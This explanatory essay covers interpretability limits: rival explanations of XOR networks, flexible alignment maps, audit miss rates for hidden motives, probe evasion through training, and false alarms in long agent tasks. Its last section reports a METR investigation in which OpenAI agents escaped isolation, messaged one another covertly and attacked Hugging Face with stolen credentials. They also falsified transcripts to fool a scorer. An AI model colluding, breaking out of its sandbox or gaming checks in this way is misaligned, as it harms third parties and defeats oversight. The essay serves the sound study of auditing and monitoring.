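Competing readings can pass the same strict tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

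One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a function of two inputs, A and B, that equals 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There is more than one way to compute it, for example:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

These procedures always give the same answer but take different intermediate steps. If both inputs are 1, "A or B" and "A and B" both equal 1, while "A and not B" and "B and not A" both equal 0.

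To find out which procedure a network follows, researchers use interchange interventions, which copy the value of an intermediate step from one run into another. For example, the step "A or B" equals 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 when only A is 1. Copying that 1 into the run with two zeros changes the procedure's output from 0 to 1. The researchers then make the same swap in the network by copying the activations that are thought to hold this step. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the procedure give the same output. Swapping a spider for an ant in Claude's activations is a similar test.

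Méloux and colleagues found that more than one procedure matched the same network with perfect accuracy. A single procedure could also match several different sets of neurons. When they instead started by looking for parts of the network that computed XOR by themselves, they found many, each with several consistent interpretations.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. A language model has an enormous number, and explanations that agree on a few prompts may disagree on others. But a large model also has far more parts that could fit a given explanation, so the result for tiny networks doesn't show whether the problem is better or worse in larger ones.

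### Matching any algorithm to any network

In language models, researchers can't assume that each step has its own neurons. They usually transform the activation first, swap part of the transformed version, and then reverse the transformation:

h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h)))

Here h is the activation and φ is the alignment map, a reversible function that is supposed to separate the steps. Most researchers use a linear map, such as a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible function, any network can match any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions.

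Two of the assumptions are, roughly, that different inputs produce different activations, so no information about the input is lost, and that the activations can lead to every possible output. The formal definition also implies that the network and the algorithm give the same answers when nobody intervenes.

The assumptions suggest why the result holds. If an activation still contains the whole input, a powerful enough map can compute any intermediate step of the algorithm from it. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The explanation then describes a computation that the map performs but the network may never have carried out.

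Sutter and colleagues tested this on the same kind of sentence as Munigety. They used a flexible map to match an algorithm for choosing the right name to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The interchange accuracy was 100 percent. They also found such matches in very small trained models that couldn't do the task.

Linear maps avoid the problem but can miss information that a model encodes in a more complicated way. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, because nobody has a principled rule for how flexible a map should be.

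The proof concerns matches between networks and algorithms, so it doesn't apply directly to activation verbalizers. But a verbalizer is also a very flexible map, with billions of weights of its own, and can add facts that aren't in the original activation. Swapping two word directions leaves much less room for an invented explanation.

### What narrows the choice

Even with these results, some explanations are better than others. Sutter and colleagues found that the map they needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on. A simple map that works on a trained model and fails on a random one is therefore some evidence that the trained model learned the algorithm. It is also reasonable to prefer a map that researchers fixed in advance to one they adjusted until it fitted.

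Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. If it only has to predict the model's behaviour or allow people to control it, several explanations might be acceptable, just as a chemist and a cook can both explain correctly why bread rises. The rival explanations of the XOR network conflict more directly, since they give different accounts at the same level of detail. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria or combining several tests for people who want to understand how the network actually works.

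How much this matters depends on the use. A tenant who wants to know whether the summary of their lease would change if clause 14 were different can use any explanation that predicts this correctly. A provider repairing the model has to change the right part of it, so if two explanations place the same step in different neurons, the provider needs to test both.

### Finding something and ruling it out

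One well-supported reading is enough to show that a model represented a concept. To show that it didn't, researchers need good reason to think their method would have found the concept at any layer, at any token and in any form.

The difference can be large. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 assistants, 100 of which have a hidden motive. It finds the motive in 15 of those 100, about the best rate in the planted-motive test, and wrongly reports one in 9 of the other 900.

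| | Hidden motive | No hidden motive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit reports a motive | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Audit reports nothing | 85 | 891 | 976 |

If the audit reports a hidden motive, the probability that the model has one rises from 10 percent to about 63 percent, but a clean result lowers it only to 8.7 percent. If the audit had found 90 of the 100 motives, a clean result would lower the probability to 1.1 percent. An auditor therefore can't say much about what a model lacks until someone measures how often the audit misses things, and only planted examples allow a direct measurement.

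Amodei argues that developers struggle to rule out dangerous behaviour because they don't understand a model's mechanisms well enough to predict it. He adds that this also makes it hard to find definitive evidence that such risks exist. Showing that a risk exists is easier than ruling it out, but it still requires a method that works.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has given up on reading everything in a model. According to podcast host Rob Wiblin's summary of their 2025 discussion, picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, this would still miss about one use of a concept in five.

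The missed cases may not be random either. Henry, who develops activation probes, cites work by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. The attack required access to the probe or control over the model's training. Ordinary users lack these, but a company has both when it trains a model against its own monitor.

### Reasoning spread over a long task

Most of the experiments so far concern a short prompt or a single answer. An agent planning a holiday might search the web, read twenty pages, save notes in a file, ask a sub-agent to compare hotels and return to its notes an hour later. If this came to 50,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream would contain about 6.6 billion numbers, a hundred times as many as for the 500-token answer. Anthropic's researchers already consider it impractical to use a natural language autoencoder to explain every token of a text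 a fifth as long.

Some of the reasoning happens elsewhere, so recording more numbers wouldn't be enough. Suppose the agent writes "avoid the hotel by the station" in its notes and follows that advice an hour later. A readout taken during booking could correctly show that the agent chose a hotel based on the note. But the reason for the note might be in the sub-agent's activations or in a review that someone had planted on a website. To find it, a reader would have to trace the note back through the file to whatever produced it.

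Google DeepMind's team wrote in its December 2025 post that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. It said that conversations with many turns, calls to outside tools and the random choice of words add complexity. One different word early on could send an agent to another website, so researchers who change an activation and rerun the task can't tell from a single run whether their change or chance caused the different result. They have to repeat the task many times, and each run may be long and expensive.

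The team responded by starting with the simplest methods, such as reading the chain of thought or changing the prompt, and trying more complicated ones only when those fail. It also wants to test explanations with predictions that could turn out wrong. For example, researchers who think they know why an agent resists being shut down should be able to find a small change to its instructions that stops the resistance.

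The post partly reflects one team's disappointment with its own earlier work, and it predates the J-lens and natural language autoencoders. But those newer methods still read one activation at a time, so it is still difficult to read a long task with them.

Probes need so little compute that they can run on every token, but false alarms accumulate over a long task. If a probe wrongly flags one token in 10,000 and its errors are independent, a task of 50,000 tokens has about a 99 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

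To limit false alarms to one task in ten, the probe could wrongly flag only about one token in 475,000. Errors probably cluster on neighbouring tokens, which would lower the real number of alarms. Even so, a provider would have to test the probe on whole tasks, since a good score on short answers is weak evidence of how often it would interrupt an hour of work.

### What investigators could read after the Hugging Face attack

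METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows what reading very long tasks involved in practice in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of exercises in breaking into software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concludes that the agents seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the exercises' scoring program worked.

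Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their main sources were about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

METR couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them. OpenAI may have examined activations without publishing the results, but the evidence METR describes consists of text and conversations with staff.

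The text alone was more than people could read. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they averaged one million, one person would need nearly 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise the transcripts, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

Those agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The summaries also tended to describe events from the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

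GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack, so METR couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators, though they saw no specific case of this. They checked some of the summaries by hand, but the agents had written well over a thousand pages of analysis.

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained falsified records of an agent's actions. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST", because a hidden process had run a different command. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but a more skilful one would have been harder to find. Many transcripts were also missing some of the agent's activity.

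Despite these faults, the written reasoning showed agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joining anyway, and it let METR reconstruct how they divided up the work. In its report, as quoted by Henry, OpenAI claims that its usual chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but wasn't running. This is the company's own estimate, made after the event.

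Other conclusions are harder to support from text. METR reports that whenever agents explained why they tampered with their transcripts, they wrote that they aimed to fool the automated scorer, never people. Those explanations can't rule out an aim the agents didn't write down, and an independent reading of the activations could have helped check for one.

Even if OpenAI didn't save those activations, investigators with access to the same model could recompute them by running complete transcripts through it again. A model's weights and the text it has processed determine its activations, so the results should match the originals apart from small numerical differences. The falsified records needn't prevent this, because according to METR the agents saw the same false results that the transcripts contain. Gaps in the transcripts would be a bigger obstacle.

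When that access isn't available, Henry suggests running a smaller open-weight model on the same text and reading its activations. Like the observer model that checks summaries, the smaller model might flag suspicious passages among millions of tokens, but it couldn't reveal the original agents' reasoning.
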